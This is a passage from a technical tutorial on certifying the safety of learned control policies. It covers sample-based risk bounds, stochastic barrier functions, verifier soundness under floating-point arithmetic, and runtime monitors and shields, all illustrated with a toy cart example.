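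The certifier must also fix N in advance and count every failure. With 100 samples, policy B passes 12% of the time, but a certifier who repeats the test up to ten times and keeps the best result passes it 73% of the time. If k samples fail, the correct bound uses the probability of seeing at most k failures:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. One failure in 1,375 raises ε from 1% to 1.2%. It also proves that the policy violates the condition somewhere, so the bound then describes how large the problem is.

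### What a clean test leaves open

A test with no violations gives no information about where any remaining violations are. They could be in a part of the state space that the system never visits or right beside its normal path.

It also doesn't show whether the policy steers toward them. Policy D passes a test with 1,375 random states about one time in four. Sampling whole runs instead of states fixes this. If 1,375 independent runs are all safe, the same formula bounds the risk per run at 1%, and the bound covers random disturbances too. It holds only for runs of the tested length. Fewer than 1% of ten-step runs expose policy D, but every 32-step run does.

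The bound also depends on the distribution the certifier sampled from. If the system in use visits some states up to c times as often as the test sampled them, the violating share can grow from ε to cε. Suppose the test covered the track evenly, but in use the cart is always between 0.9 and 1. That interval is a twentieth of the track, so c is 20, and a bound of 1% becomes 20%. If the system can visit states that the test distribution excludes, c is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

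The formula also requires that the policy does not depend on the samples. If the same samples are used to choose a policy from a fixed list, the certifier can correct for this by dividing β by the length of the list. With 1,000 candidates, this raises the number of samples needed from 1,375 to 2,062. Training chooses from infinitely many candidates, so it needs a different argument.

### When the test samples were also the training samples

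In the *scenario approach*, an engineer chooses d parameters to maximise a reward, subject to the constraints at N random states. The reward must be concave and each constraint convex in the parameters, so that any local optimum is also global.

In such a problem, at most d of the N constraints determine the solution, so the other N − d states act as test samples. For a fixed choice of the d states, the probability that the solution satisfies the constraints at all the others even though V exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Summing over all choices shows that the probability that V exceeds ε is at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

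A sharper version follows from a theorem that Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, take from earlier work on scenario optimisation. If the engineer keeps all N constraints, it requires

Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

With one parameter, this is the same as the clean-sample bound. Suppose the engineer trains only the height of policy B's bump and takes the largest height that satisfies the constraint at all of 1,375 random states. Then, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the resulting policy violates the constraint on at most 1% of the track, and the engineer doesn't need a separate test to establish this.

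The scenario approach needs about 3,260 samples for ten parameters and more than a million for 10,000. A neural network policy does not qualify, because its constraints are not convex in the weights. It is simpler to test the trained network on 1,375 fresh states. The scenario approach is more useful when the design has few parameters and each sample is hard to collect, such as a run on a real machine.

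### Constraint sampling in approximate linear programs

One reinforcement learning method does have convex constraints. The optimal value function, here the lowest expected discounted cost from each state, is the largest function V that satisfies

V(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] for every state s and action a,

where c is the cost of the step and s′ is the next state. *Approximate linear programming* replaces V with a weighted sum of ℓ fixed *basis functions* and optimises the weights. The constraints are linear in the weights, but there is still one for each pair of state and action. In 2004, Daniela Pucci de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy analysed what happens if one keeps only a random sample of these constraints.

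Jiang, Zong and Ye (2025), in *Adaptive Resolving Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximations*, restate their theorem as requiring on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) ln(1/β) samples. The number of basis functions does not appear in this form, but it has to matter, because a linear program with fewer constraints than weights usually has no finite optimum. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, use a scenario bound that includes it:

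N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2ℓ + (2ℓ/ε) ln(2/ε).

For ten basis functions, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 13,380 samples, about four times as many as the sharper bound. Neither count depends on the number of states. Fathi and Lee use 50,000 samples in their experiments on inventory and queueing problems. For five basis functions, this gives ε of about 0.2% at the same confidence.

A violated constraint in this program is an error in the value estimate and not a safety violation. Fathi and Lee prove that sampling adds at most

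(2κε/(1 − γ)) × (the worst violation under the optimal policy's actions)

to the average error. With γ = 0.99, κ = 1 and ε = 0.2%, the factor in front is 0.4. Random sampling bounds how common violations are but not how large the worst one is, so a rare, large violation could still ruin the estimate.

The constant κ plays the role of c above. It compares how often the optimal policy visits the violating states with how often they are sampled. Earlier work typically avoided the issue by sampling from the states that the optimal policy visits, but those states are unknown until the problem is solved.

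Fathi and Lee prove their results for finite sets of states and actions, then list the conditions for extending them to continuous sets. The sets must be compact (closed and bounded), the cost and the transition probabilities must vary continuously, and some choice of weights must satisfy every constraint strictly. The error bound also requires a finite κ, which is possible only if the sampling has a nonzero chance of drawing from every set of states that the optimal policy has a nonzero chance of visiting.

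This last condition can fail for the cart. Suppose policy A is optimal. From a fixed start at x = 1, the cart visits only 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and a uniform sample hits these states with probability zero. A random start does not solve the problem, because the visits pile up near x = 0 and their density there has no upper limit for γ = 0.99. Random disturbances spread the visits out, which is why such theorems usually assume that the next state has a probability density.

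Their algorithm learns new basis functions as it runs, and each one depends on the previous solution and hence on the previous sample. They therefore draw a new sample after adding each function. Hand-picked states can stay in the program throughout if the engineer fixes them before the random draw. They write that the algorithm's termination still does not guarantee a uniformly small error over the state space.

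### From a small share to every state

If the states that violate a condition occupy a small enough volume, a Lipschitz constant can extend the guarantee to the whole region, as Mulagaleti and Del Prete show in the random-sample version of their method. A set of small volume can't contain a large ball, so every state in it is close to a state outside it, where the condition holds. The Lipschitz margin covers the distance between the two.

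Suppose the certifier requires a slack of m at every sample, and call a state weak if its slack is below m. After N clean samples, weak states make up at most a share ε of the region S, with confidence 1 − β. Let S be a box with n dimensions and sides of at least 2R. Around any state in the box, including a corner, at least a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the ball of radius R lies inside the box. If cₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, this piece has a volume of at least cₙ(R/2)ⁿ. Now suppose that

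ε · vol(S) < cₙ(R/2)ⁿ.

The piece then must contain a state that is not weak, so every state x is within distance R of a state with slack m. Hence g(x) ≤ −m + LR, and setting R = m/L gives g(x) ≤ 0.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete compare the weak set with a whole ball, which is not enough at the edge of the region. If the weak states are the interval from 0 to w at the end of a line, the largest ball among them has radius w/2, but the state 0 is a distance w from the nearest good state. In a box, doubling the radius fixes this but multiplies the number of samples by about 2ⁿ. Their bound on the weak share, 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)), is also looser than necessary, so reaching 1% at β = 10⁻⁶ takes 3,387 clean samples instead of 1,375.

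Policy C has L = 13.3 and a slack of at least 0.2, so R is 0.015 and ε must be 0.75%. Checking about 1,830 random states certifies the whole track with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, whereas checking 67 grid states certifies it with certainty.

In more dimensions, the required ε shrinks exponentially. For a box of side 2, R = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶:

| State variables | Required ε | Random samples | Grid states |
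|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 546 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.049% | 28,000 | 841 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 2,560,000 |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

At a million evaluations per second, a problem with six variables takes eight days, compared with about four hours for the grid. Mulagaleti and Del Prete acknowledge the exponential growth and leave tighter bounds to future work. Each layer of their safe set also needs its own test, so the probabilities of error add up. With 32 layers and β = 10⁻⁶ for each, the total probability of error is at most 32 in a million.

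A certifier who can choose where to evaluate g should therefore use a grid. The random version is for data from independent random states that nobody can choose. Covering a region with random states still takes many samples, because random testing needs few samples only when it may miss a small set of states.

### Random dynamics and expected decrease

Random disturbances can make a run unsafe even if the policy would keep it safe without them. If the disturbances are small enough, a worst-case analysis can still prove that every run is safe. Suppose a random push moves the cart by up to 0.2 at each step. Policy A moves a cart at the edge to 0.8, so a push can take it no further than 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and it never leaves the track. With pushes of up to 0.3, the cart can reach 1.1, which is off the track, so the certifier instead needs to bound the probability that this happens during a run.

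A *stochastic barrier function* W provides one. It is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 at every unsafe state, and it does not increase on average:

E[W(x⁺)] ≤ W(x) at every safe state x.

A random process with this last property is called a *supermartingale*. The probability that a run from x₀ ever becomes unsafe is then at most W(x₀). We can prove this by freezing each run at the first unsafe state it reaches. The average of W over all runs starts at W(x₀) and never rises. After T steps, W is at least 1 on every run that has become unsafe and at least 0 on the rest, so its average is at least the share of runs that have become unsafe. That share is at most W(x₀) for every T, and so over unlimited time.

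For example, let a faulty motor halve the cart's distance from the middle in 80% of steps and double it in the other 20%. With W(x) = x²,

E[W(x⁺)] = 0.8 · x²/4 + 0.2 · 4x² = x²,

so the condition holds exactly. A cart that starts 0.1 from the middle leaves the track with a probability of at most 1%. The true value is 0.4%, since the cart needs four more doublings than halvings to leave.

The condition fails for policy A when the pushes are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. E[W(x⁺)] is then 0.64x² + 0.03, which is greater than x² near the middle of the track, where the pushes matter more than the correction. No other W would give a useful bound for an unlimited time, because the cart will, with probability 1, eventually meet a series of pushes that takes it off the track.

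For a limited number of steps, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use a weaker condition that lets W grow by up to b per step on average:

E[W(x⁺)] ≤ W(x) + b.

By the same argument, the risk within H steps is at most W(x₀) + bH. With W = x², b is 0.03, so for a cart that starts in the middle, the bound is 30% after ten steps and exceeds 100% by step 34, where it no longer guarantees anything. With W = x⁴, b falls to 0.0072 and the ten-step bound to 7.2%. The bound depends heavily on W, and Mathiesen and colleagues train a neural network to find a good one. For a model of a vehicle, their network certified a safety probability of 87%, while a method based on sum-of-squares polynomials certified 0% or ran out of computing resources.

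### Bounding the expectation over cells

The expected-decrease condition must still hold at every safe state, and it now contains an average over the noise that has no formula if W is a neural network. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore divide both the states and the noise values into cells:

1. For each pair of a state cell and a noise cell, compute linear bounds on W at the next state by linear bound propagation.
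2. Weight the upper bounds by the probabilities of the noise cells and add them up, which gives an upper bound on E[W(x⁺)] over the state cell.
3. Subtract a lower bound on W(x). The largest result over all the state cells, or zero if it is negative, is a valid b.
4. Split the cells where the bounds are loosest, and repeat.

For the cart with W = x² and the state cell [0, 0.1], plain intervals show how splitting the noise into cells tightens the bound on E[W(x⁺)]. With one noise cell, the next state is at most 0.38 from the middle, so the bound is 0.144. With three equal noise cells, the largest values of W are 0.09, 0.032 and 0.144, and their average gives a bound of 0.089. The true maximum of E[W(x⁺)] over the state cell is 0.036, so the certifier would need more cells to get close to it.

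A loose estimate in a single state cell can make the final bound too loose to be useful, because the worst cell determines b for the whole region and the bound multiplies b by H.

### Which condition to use

Many tasks end when the system reaches a target, so it only has to stay safe until then. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares conditions that bound the probability of reaching a target before becoming unsafe.

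| Condition | Additional requirement | Search for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A stochastic barrier function, plus a second function that falls on average by a fixed amount per step until the target | A positive chance of staying safe forever | Convex |
| One function that falls on average by a fixed amount or factor | A set that no disturbance can push the system out of | Not convex |
| One bounded function h with h(x) ≤ λE[h(x⁺)], for some λ below 1 | None of the above | Convex once λ is fixed |
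| Two functions, where the first may not fall on average and limits how slowly the second rises | The second function must be bounded | Convex |

All of these conditions are sound, but a system can meet its target probability without satisfying them. The third and fourth are closest to exact. For a single starting state, Cao and colleagues report that suitable functions always exist if the required probability is strictly below the true probability.

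The third condition works for the cart with pushes of up to 0.3, but the first is useless because the cart has no chance of staying on the track forever. Let the target be the states within 0.3 of the middle, and take h(x) = 1 − x², which is at most zero off the track. Outside the target, h(x) ≤ 0.998 E[h(x⁺)], so the probability of reaching the target before leaving the track is at least h(x₀), which is 64% for x₀ = 0.6.

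Badings and colleagues verify certificates defined by the second condition. If noise can push the system out of the set on which the function is defined, the expectation is undefined and the proof fails. Cao and colleagues point out that this can be fixed by defining the function outside the set as well and requiring it to be as large there as at unsafe states.

In their experiments, semidefinite programming found polynomial certificates for a predator-prey model with a required probability of 90%, even under the restrictive first condition. A counterexample-guided loop found no neural certificate for that system. But the networks had only two hidden layers of four or eight units, and the loop stopped after ten rounds, so this failure is weak evidence about larger networks.

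### Bounding the risk on an abstraction

A certifier can also bound the risk without a certificate function, by adding probabilities to the transitions in a state abstraction. For each pair of cells, they bound the probability of moving from any state in the first cell to the second cell. They then calculate the risk backward from the last step, always assuming the least favourable probabilities within those bounds.

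Take the same noisy cart, and let the inner cell contain the states within 0.5 of the middle and the outer cell the rest of the track. A cart in the inner cell moves to the outer one with probability at most 1/3 and cannot leave the track directly. A cart in the outer cell leaves with probability at most 1/6, and in the worst case it has no chance of returning to the inner cell. With t steps left, the bounds on the risk satisfy

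p_inner(t) = ⅔ p_inner(t − 1) + ⅓ p_outer(t − 1),
p_outer(t) = ⅙ + ⅚ p_outer(t − 1).

Starting from zero, this gives a bound of 14% on the risk over three steps from the inner cell. The true three-step risk from the middle is zero, because even the largest pushes need five steps to move the cart off the track. The bound is higher because the abstraction treats every cart in the outer cell as if it were at the very edge. With cells a tenth wide, the three-step bound from the middle is also zero.

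*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Edoardo Bacci and David Parker, applies probabilistic model checking to such an abstraction. Prashant and Easwaran object that such methods depend on an accurate model and do not scale to complex environments.

### Probably approximately safe policies

Prashant and Easwaran work without a model and label whole runs as safe or unsafe. Labeling whole runs lets them express requirements that no single state can violate, such as a limit on average speed.

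The method first trains a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on images of the environment. A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. The method uses 1,000 runs to fit two linear barrier functions, one strict and one lenient, in this compressed space. A form of the scenario theorem that allows some violated constraints gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, with β = 0.001.

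The states between the two barriers are those whose safety is uncertain. In a second phase, training starts from initial states that tend to lead there. The table shows the bounds and the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, for a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and a cart with a pole (CartPole):

| Training | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
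| First phase only | 11–41% | 0.62 | 21–48% | 0.80 |
| Second phase, their method | 9–18% | 0.94 | 10–15% | 0.96 |
| Second phase, ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 0.81 | 21–43% | 0.91 |
| Second phase, curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 0.96 | 10–19% | 0.95 |

Their method gives the lowest upper bound in both environments. Its bound is much lower than that of ordinary training but only slightly lower than that of curriculum adversarial training, which exposes the agent to deliberate disturbances. A bound of 15% or 18% still allows about one run in six to be unsafe, which is far too many for a machine that can injure someone.

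The bounds themselves are probably somewhat too low. Prashant and Easwaran compute them from a simplified formula,

ε = (k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/β))) / N,

where k is the number of violations and d the number of parameters. For k = 0 and d = 1, it gives ε = 0 for any number of runs, yet no finite test can rule out a very small risk. The clean-sample bound for 1,000 runs at this confidence is 0.69%. With three parameters and 100 violations, the formula gives 14%, while the theorem behind it requires about 16%.

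If the certifier only needs the risk per run of a finished policy, counting failures in a fresh set of runs is simpler and requires neither the barriers nor the autoencoder. The barriers show where the policy is unreliable, which a count of failures cannot do. Both approaches assume that test runs follow the same distribution as runs in deployment.

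## Checking the assumptions before and during deployment

A safety proof shows that the system stays in a set S if certain assumptions hold. A verifier checks the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion, but usually not the assumptions themselves. Engineers have to test those separately, partly before deployment and partly while the system runs.

### The region and the dynamics

The invariance proof applies only while the system is in S. Policy B, for example, passes the check only on [−0.9, 0.9], and a push can move the cart out of that set and into the bump. If pushes of up to w can occur during a step, the certifier has to check |F(x)| + w ≤ 0.9, which holds for w up to 0.18. The control software can also evaluate h(x) at every step and raise an alarm if it is positive.

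S must also be bounded, because a finite grid covers only a bounded region. If a robot records its heading as a running total of degrees, that total will eventually exceed any bound if the robot keeps turning in one direction. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine keeps the heading bounded and avoids a jump at 360 degrees.

The Lipschitz lemma also assumes that g cannot jump between checked states, an assumption that contact and switching break. Suppose a faulty piece of track between 0.94 and 0.96 throws the cart 0.3 to the right. Under policy A the cart then lands at 1.05 or beyond, but none of the 21 grid states lies on the faulty piece. No Lipschitz constant describes such a jump. Across the edge of the faulty piece, two states 0.01 apart give a slope of about 30, and two states 0.001 apart give about 300. In test data, slopes that keep growing as the states get closer together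 are a sign of a jump.

If engineers know where the jump occurs, they can divide the region there and check each part with its own dynamics. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use a logic made for models that combine discrete switches with differential equations. If engineers don't know where the jump occurs, the certifier can treat it as a model error of 0.3. That exceeds policy A's slack of 0.2 at the edge, so the check fails for the track as a whole, but the cart is still safe on [−0.9, 0.9] because it never reaches the faulty piece.

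### The Lipschitz constant

The grid margin Lτ is large enough only if L is a true upper bound, and sampled slopes cannot provide one. Even a bound computed from the network's weights can be too low. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that the spectral norms in such bounds come from iterative approximations. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. Gram iteration is safer because it approaches the norm from above.

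Logged data can refute a claimed Lipschitz constant L. If a cart under policy B moves from 0.927 to 0.954 and then to 1.21, the two transitions give a slope of 9.5, so a claimed constant of 0.8 is wrong. In this example, the error shows up only once the cart has left the track, so the bound needs to be justified from the physics or the formulas before deployment. A new load or a worn motor can invalidate that justification later.

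### Error bounds that must hold at all states together

When a Gaussian process models the dynamics, the proof adds a margin of βσ for model error, and this margin must cover the error at all states at once. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured what happens when it doesn't. They studied SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a system, such as a controller on a real robot, by trying only settings that a Gaussian process indicates are safe. The theoretical formula for β requires an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, but to their knowledge, every earlier implementation had used a rule of thumb instead.

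They first drew 100 random functions with a known norm and generated 10,000 data sets for each. With β = 2, the value Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their pendulum, the function left the interval at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average. The intervals therefore seem to have failed almost always for some functions and hardly ever for others, and an engineer with one machine can't tell which kind of function the machine has.

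They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function:

| Choice of β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with a norm bound that was too low | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The formula was set to allow violations in at most 1% of the 10,000 runs, or 100 runs. With the wrong norm bound, 13 times as many runs had violations.

These were favourable conditions, since the kernel was correct and the noise had the assumed distribution. On a real machine nobody knows the true norm, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to bound it using realistic engineering knowledge. A very cautious guess can make the intervals so wide that the algorithm never tries anything new. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently be made safe in practice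 if their safety depends on such a bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes an algorithm that deliberately over-estimates the norm from data, and proves a guarantee of the algorithm's safety.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on two quantities that engineers are more likely to know, a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the measurement noise. In the sign convention used here, a measurement y of g at x′ shows that every x with

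y + E + L‖x − x′‖ ≤ 0

is safe. This is the grid lemma with an allowance for noise. The Gaussian process then only decides which safe setting to try next, so a badly chosen β can slow the search but can't cause a violation. The price is that the original proof that the search explores enough no longer applies. L still has to be correct, and estimating it on the machine would require trying settings before anyone knows that they are safe.

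An engineer can test a claimed error bound against transitions that the model was not trained on. A single transition outside the interval refutes the claim, apart from the small probability of failure that the claim allows. If all the transitions lie inside, the clean-sample bound limits how often the interval fails, which is useful but weaker than a bound that holds at every state.

### Sensor errors and delays

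The proof evaluates the policy at the true state, but the deployed policy acts on a measurement. This difference can invalidate Policy B's certificate for [−0.9, 0.9]. If the cart is at 0.9, still inside the certified set, and the sensor reads 0.95, the policy responds to the bump and shifts the cart 0.31 to the right, to 1.21, where it fails.

The certifier can include the sensor error e as an extra variable and require

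x + π(x + e) to be in S for every x in S and every |e| ≤ ē.

For policy B this holds for errors of up to 2.4 cm. A sensor delay has a similar effect, since a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m during a delay of 0.1 s. A second sensor helps to detect such errors during operation if the two don't share a fault.

### Safety between time steps

A discrete-time certificate covers only the states at each time step, so the system can still violate a constraint between steps. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and updates its state every 0.1 s moves 2 m per step. It can hit a wall one metre thick even though the model places it in front of the wall at one step and behind it at the next. Simulations with the same time step also miss the collision, but one with a much shorter step will show it.

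A speed limit gives a simple margin. Let v be the highest speed and Δ the length of a step. Every moment is within Δ/2 of either the last step or the next one, so the system is always within vΔ/2 of a state at which the condition was met. If L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, the certifier needs

h(x) ≤ −L_h vΔ/2 at every step.

For the drone, this means keeping 1 m away from the wall. A limit a on the acceleration allows a smaller margin, because the path then stays within aΔ²/8 of the straight line between the two positions. With a = 10 m/s², the margin is 1.25 cm, but the certifier has to check the whole line, not just its ends.

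Proofs of continuous-time certificates assume that the policy adjusts its action at every instant, but a real controller holds each action for a whole step. During a step of length Δ, a state with maximum speed v can move by up to vΔ. The condition on the rate of change of h therefore needs a margin of vΔ times the Lipschitz constant of that rate with respect to the state, for a fixed action.

### The definition of unsafe

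The proof shows that the system avoids the states marked as unsafe, whether or not these are the dangerous ones. In the running example, x is the position of the cart's middle. If the cart is 20 cm long, its front wheels leave the track at x = 0.9, so the cart can fall even if the proof for [−1, 1] is correct.

Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons why a requirement such as "never collide" is hard to write down. Road safety involves traffic rules as well as collisions, and an overly cautious definition may allow only trivial behaviour, such as standing still at an intersection.

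Small errors in a formula are also easy to miss. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) illustrate their method with an example they call highly simplified, in which an agent on a line moves from x to x + a and must never go below zero. They encode this requirement as "if x < 1, then a must not be below −1", but that rule allows a = −0.8 at x = 0.5, which takes the agent to −0.3. The correct condition is x + a ≥ 0.

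A solver can find this kind of error by searching for a state and action that satisfy the written rule but break the intended one. Engineers can also evaluate g on recordings of accidents and near misses, where it should be positive. Some requirements depend on the past, such as a rule against returning to the same place within a certain number of steps. A condition on the current position alone cannot express such a rule, so Kim and colleagues add a memory to the state.

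### The network that actually runs

The deployed controller may differ from the one the verifier analysed, because someone retrained the policy after the check or because the deployed program scales its inputs differently. Comparing checksums of the two policy files catches the first mistake. Running the deployed program on a fixed list of states and comparing its actions with those of the verified controller catches many cases of the second.

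The same network file can compute different functions on different hardware. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that such differences can completely change the behaviour of a network designed to exploit them. One of the paper's digit classifiers was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11% in 32-bit. Another was right on 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and on 98.11% when it handled ten.

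In all ten configurations tested, the eight verifiers missed both the behaviour that depended on number format and the hardest version of the behaviour that depended on the order of operations. They had analysed the network in exact arithmetic, where the harmful behaviour doesn't exist. An ordinary policy is unlikely to contain such behaviour by accident, but a policy from an untrusted supplier could.

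According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation covers a deployed network if the deployment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and order of operations. They do not provide such a verifier. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound.

Rounding can make a network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray uses the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds a bound on the difference between the exact and rounded outputs over the whole region. This is the representation-error rule from earlier, with rounding as the error.

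For three normally trained image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, Murray searched the test images and found none. Murray then altered the networks so that very large intermediate values cancelled each other. The networks' accuracy hardly changed, but the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for the digits and 7.9% of the certificates for one of the other data sets.

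For policy B's formula, 32-bit rounding changes the next state by roughly a millionth, so a slack of 0.2 is more than enough. A certifier should be more careful when a network has very large intermediate values or a condition holds with almost no slack.

### The verifier's own arithmetic

Separately, rounding inside the verifier can make a computed upper bound lower than the true one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that errors in either the verifier or the deployed network can invalidate the guarantee. Szász and colleagues also ran an older attack that targets the verifier's calculations. The attack succeeded against three of the eight configurations that could process it, all of which used numerical optimisation.

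Ordinary programming errors can also make a verifier's result incorrect. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains neural networks with known counterexamples that are hard for verifiers to find. A verifier that certifies such a network must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, and helped the developers of the library underlying the first two fix one of the bugs.

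The verification competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers also run every counterexample with fixed software versions, which makes the results reproducible. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary counts as valid may still depend on the details of the calculation.

A certifier can run two quick tests on the tool. The first is to give it a policy known to fail, such as policy B on the whole track. The second is to sample states in each cell and compare the values of g with the tool's upper bound. ACT, one of the tools in the competition, does this automatically. Any value that exceeds the bound by more than rounding error reveals a bug. Neither test proves the tool is correct, so a second verifier with different code is worth running if an error would have serious consequences.

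### Monitors that check the model and the certificate

Some assumptions can fail after deployment, so the machine needs to keep checking them. The simplest monitor compares each transition with the model. For the cart with the imprecise motor, it would test whether

|x⁺ − (x + u)| ≤ 0.05,

where x⁺ is the measured next state. Fulton and Platzer generate such tests automatically from a verified model, with a proof that the tests are correct. While the observed transitions fit the model, their learning agent may choose only verified actions, and the safety proof applies to it. After a mismatch the agent may try any action, and it learns to return to conditions that the model describes. The guarantee no longer holds during that time, and the monitor can report a mismatch only after it has happened.

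A monitor can also look ahead. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check a barrier function only near the current state, which avoids covering the whole region. At each observation, their monitor does the following:

1. Enclose all the states that the system could reach within the lookahead time. This requires a model and limits on the actions, but no access to the policy.
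2. If this enclosure contains no unsafe state, continue.
3. Otherwise, find where the boundary h(x) = 0 runs through the enclosure, and check the barrier conditions on the linear pieces of h there.
4. If a condition fails, give a warning so that a backup controller can take over.

The monitor must also account for the states between observations. Suppose it observes the system every ε seconds and the backup needs T seconds to react. Each check must take less than ε seconds. A check that starts now may finish only just before the next observation, and its result has to remain valid until the following check finishes, up to 2ε seconds from now. Each check must therefore cover the next 2ε + T seconds. For the braking car at 20 m/s, T is at least 2 s.

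Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another one, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 s. An offline verifier had proved two small barrier networks correct, and the monitor gave no warnings for them. The verifier had timed out after two hours on a network with 8 layers and had found an error in one with 16. For these two, the number of runs with a warning, out of 323, grew with the lookahead:

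| Lookahead | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 5 |
| 8 s | 26 | 31 |
| 12 s | 63 | 68 |
| 16 s | 113 | 124 |
| 20 s | 164 | 181 |

A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the enclosure, but the satellite might never reach that point. The warning counts therefore don't measure how many crashes the monitor prevented. A longer lookahead probably gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

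The checks took less than 16 ms per step on average, but the proof requires every check to finish in time, so the slowest check matters more. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks take longer near the boundary of the safe set, where the monitor has more pieces to examine. If the satellite is already about to leave the set, the backup may also be too late.

### A shield needs a safe action at every state

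A monitor only gives a warning, while a shield, like those in REVEL, also replaces the action. Without a shield, the certifier has to prove that S is invariant under the learned policy. With a shield, the certifier only has to prove control invariance, meaning that every state in S has an available action that keeps the system in S, regardless of the learned policy.

In the braking task, a shield that only prevents the distance d from becoming negative on the next step would let the car drive on until a crash was unavoidable. If the shield instead keeps d at or above the stopping distance, full braking is a safe action in every state the shield allows.

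Kim and colleagues call a shield *proper* if it can return a safe action at every state. They write that most shields in the literature have states where no action meets all the requirements. Before deployment, their method uses a logical solver to check that a safe action exists whatever the observations are. The shield is meant for policies that are good but imperfect. Without a shield, for example, their navigation robot reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%.

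### Returning to a backup controller

The whole-region proof is easier if it only has to cover a simple backup controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assume a linear backup controller and a set that is invariant under it. Before each step, the shield uses a Gaussian process to predict, with uncertainty, what would happen if the learned policy acted once and the backup then took over. If the ellipsoids of predicted states stay in the allowed region and end inside the invariant set, the shield allows the learned action. Otherwise, the backup acts.

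The shield's safety guarantee works by induction. Each learned action that the shield allows comes with an escape route, so if the next check fails, the backup can follow the route found by the previous check. Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities add up. With a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step, the probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be at least 90%.

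At the end of training, the shield had a measured safety probability of 1.000 in all ten test environments, averaged over five runs. It allowed violations early in training because the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated. Safety also reduced the reward in some tasks. In one cart-and-pole task, the shielded agent scored 30.7, while an agent trained with an ordinary cost constraint scored 152 with a safety probability of 0.980.

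The largest test was a hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The backup kept the robot upright, which earned 1,000 points. Goodall and Belardinelli describe finding large enough invariant sets for systems with contact as an open problem. The theorem also assumes Lipschitz dynamics and calibrated error bounds, so the shield depends on several of the assumptions above.

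### Running the shield only where it is needed

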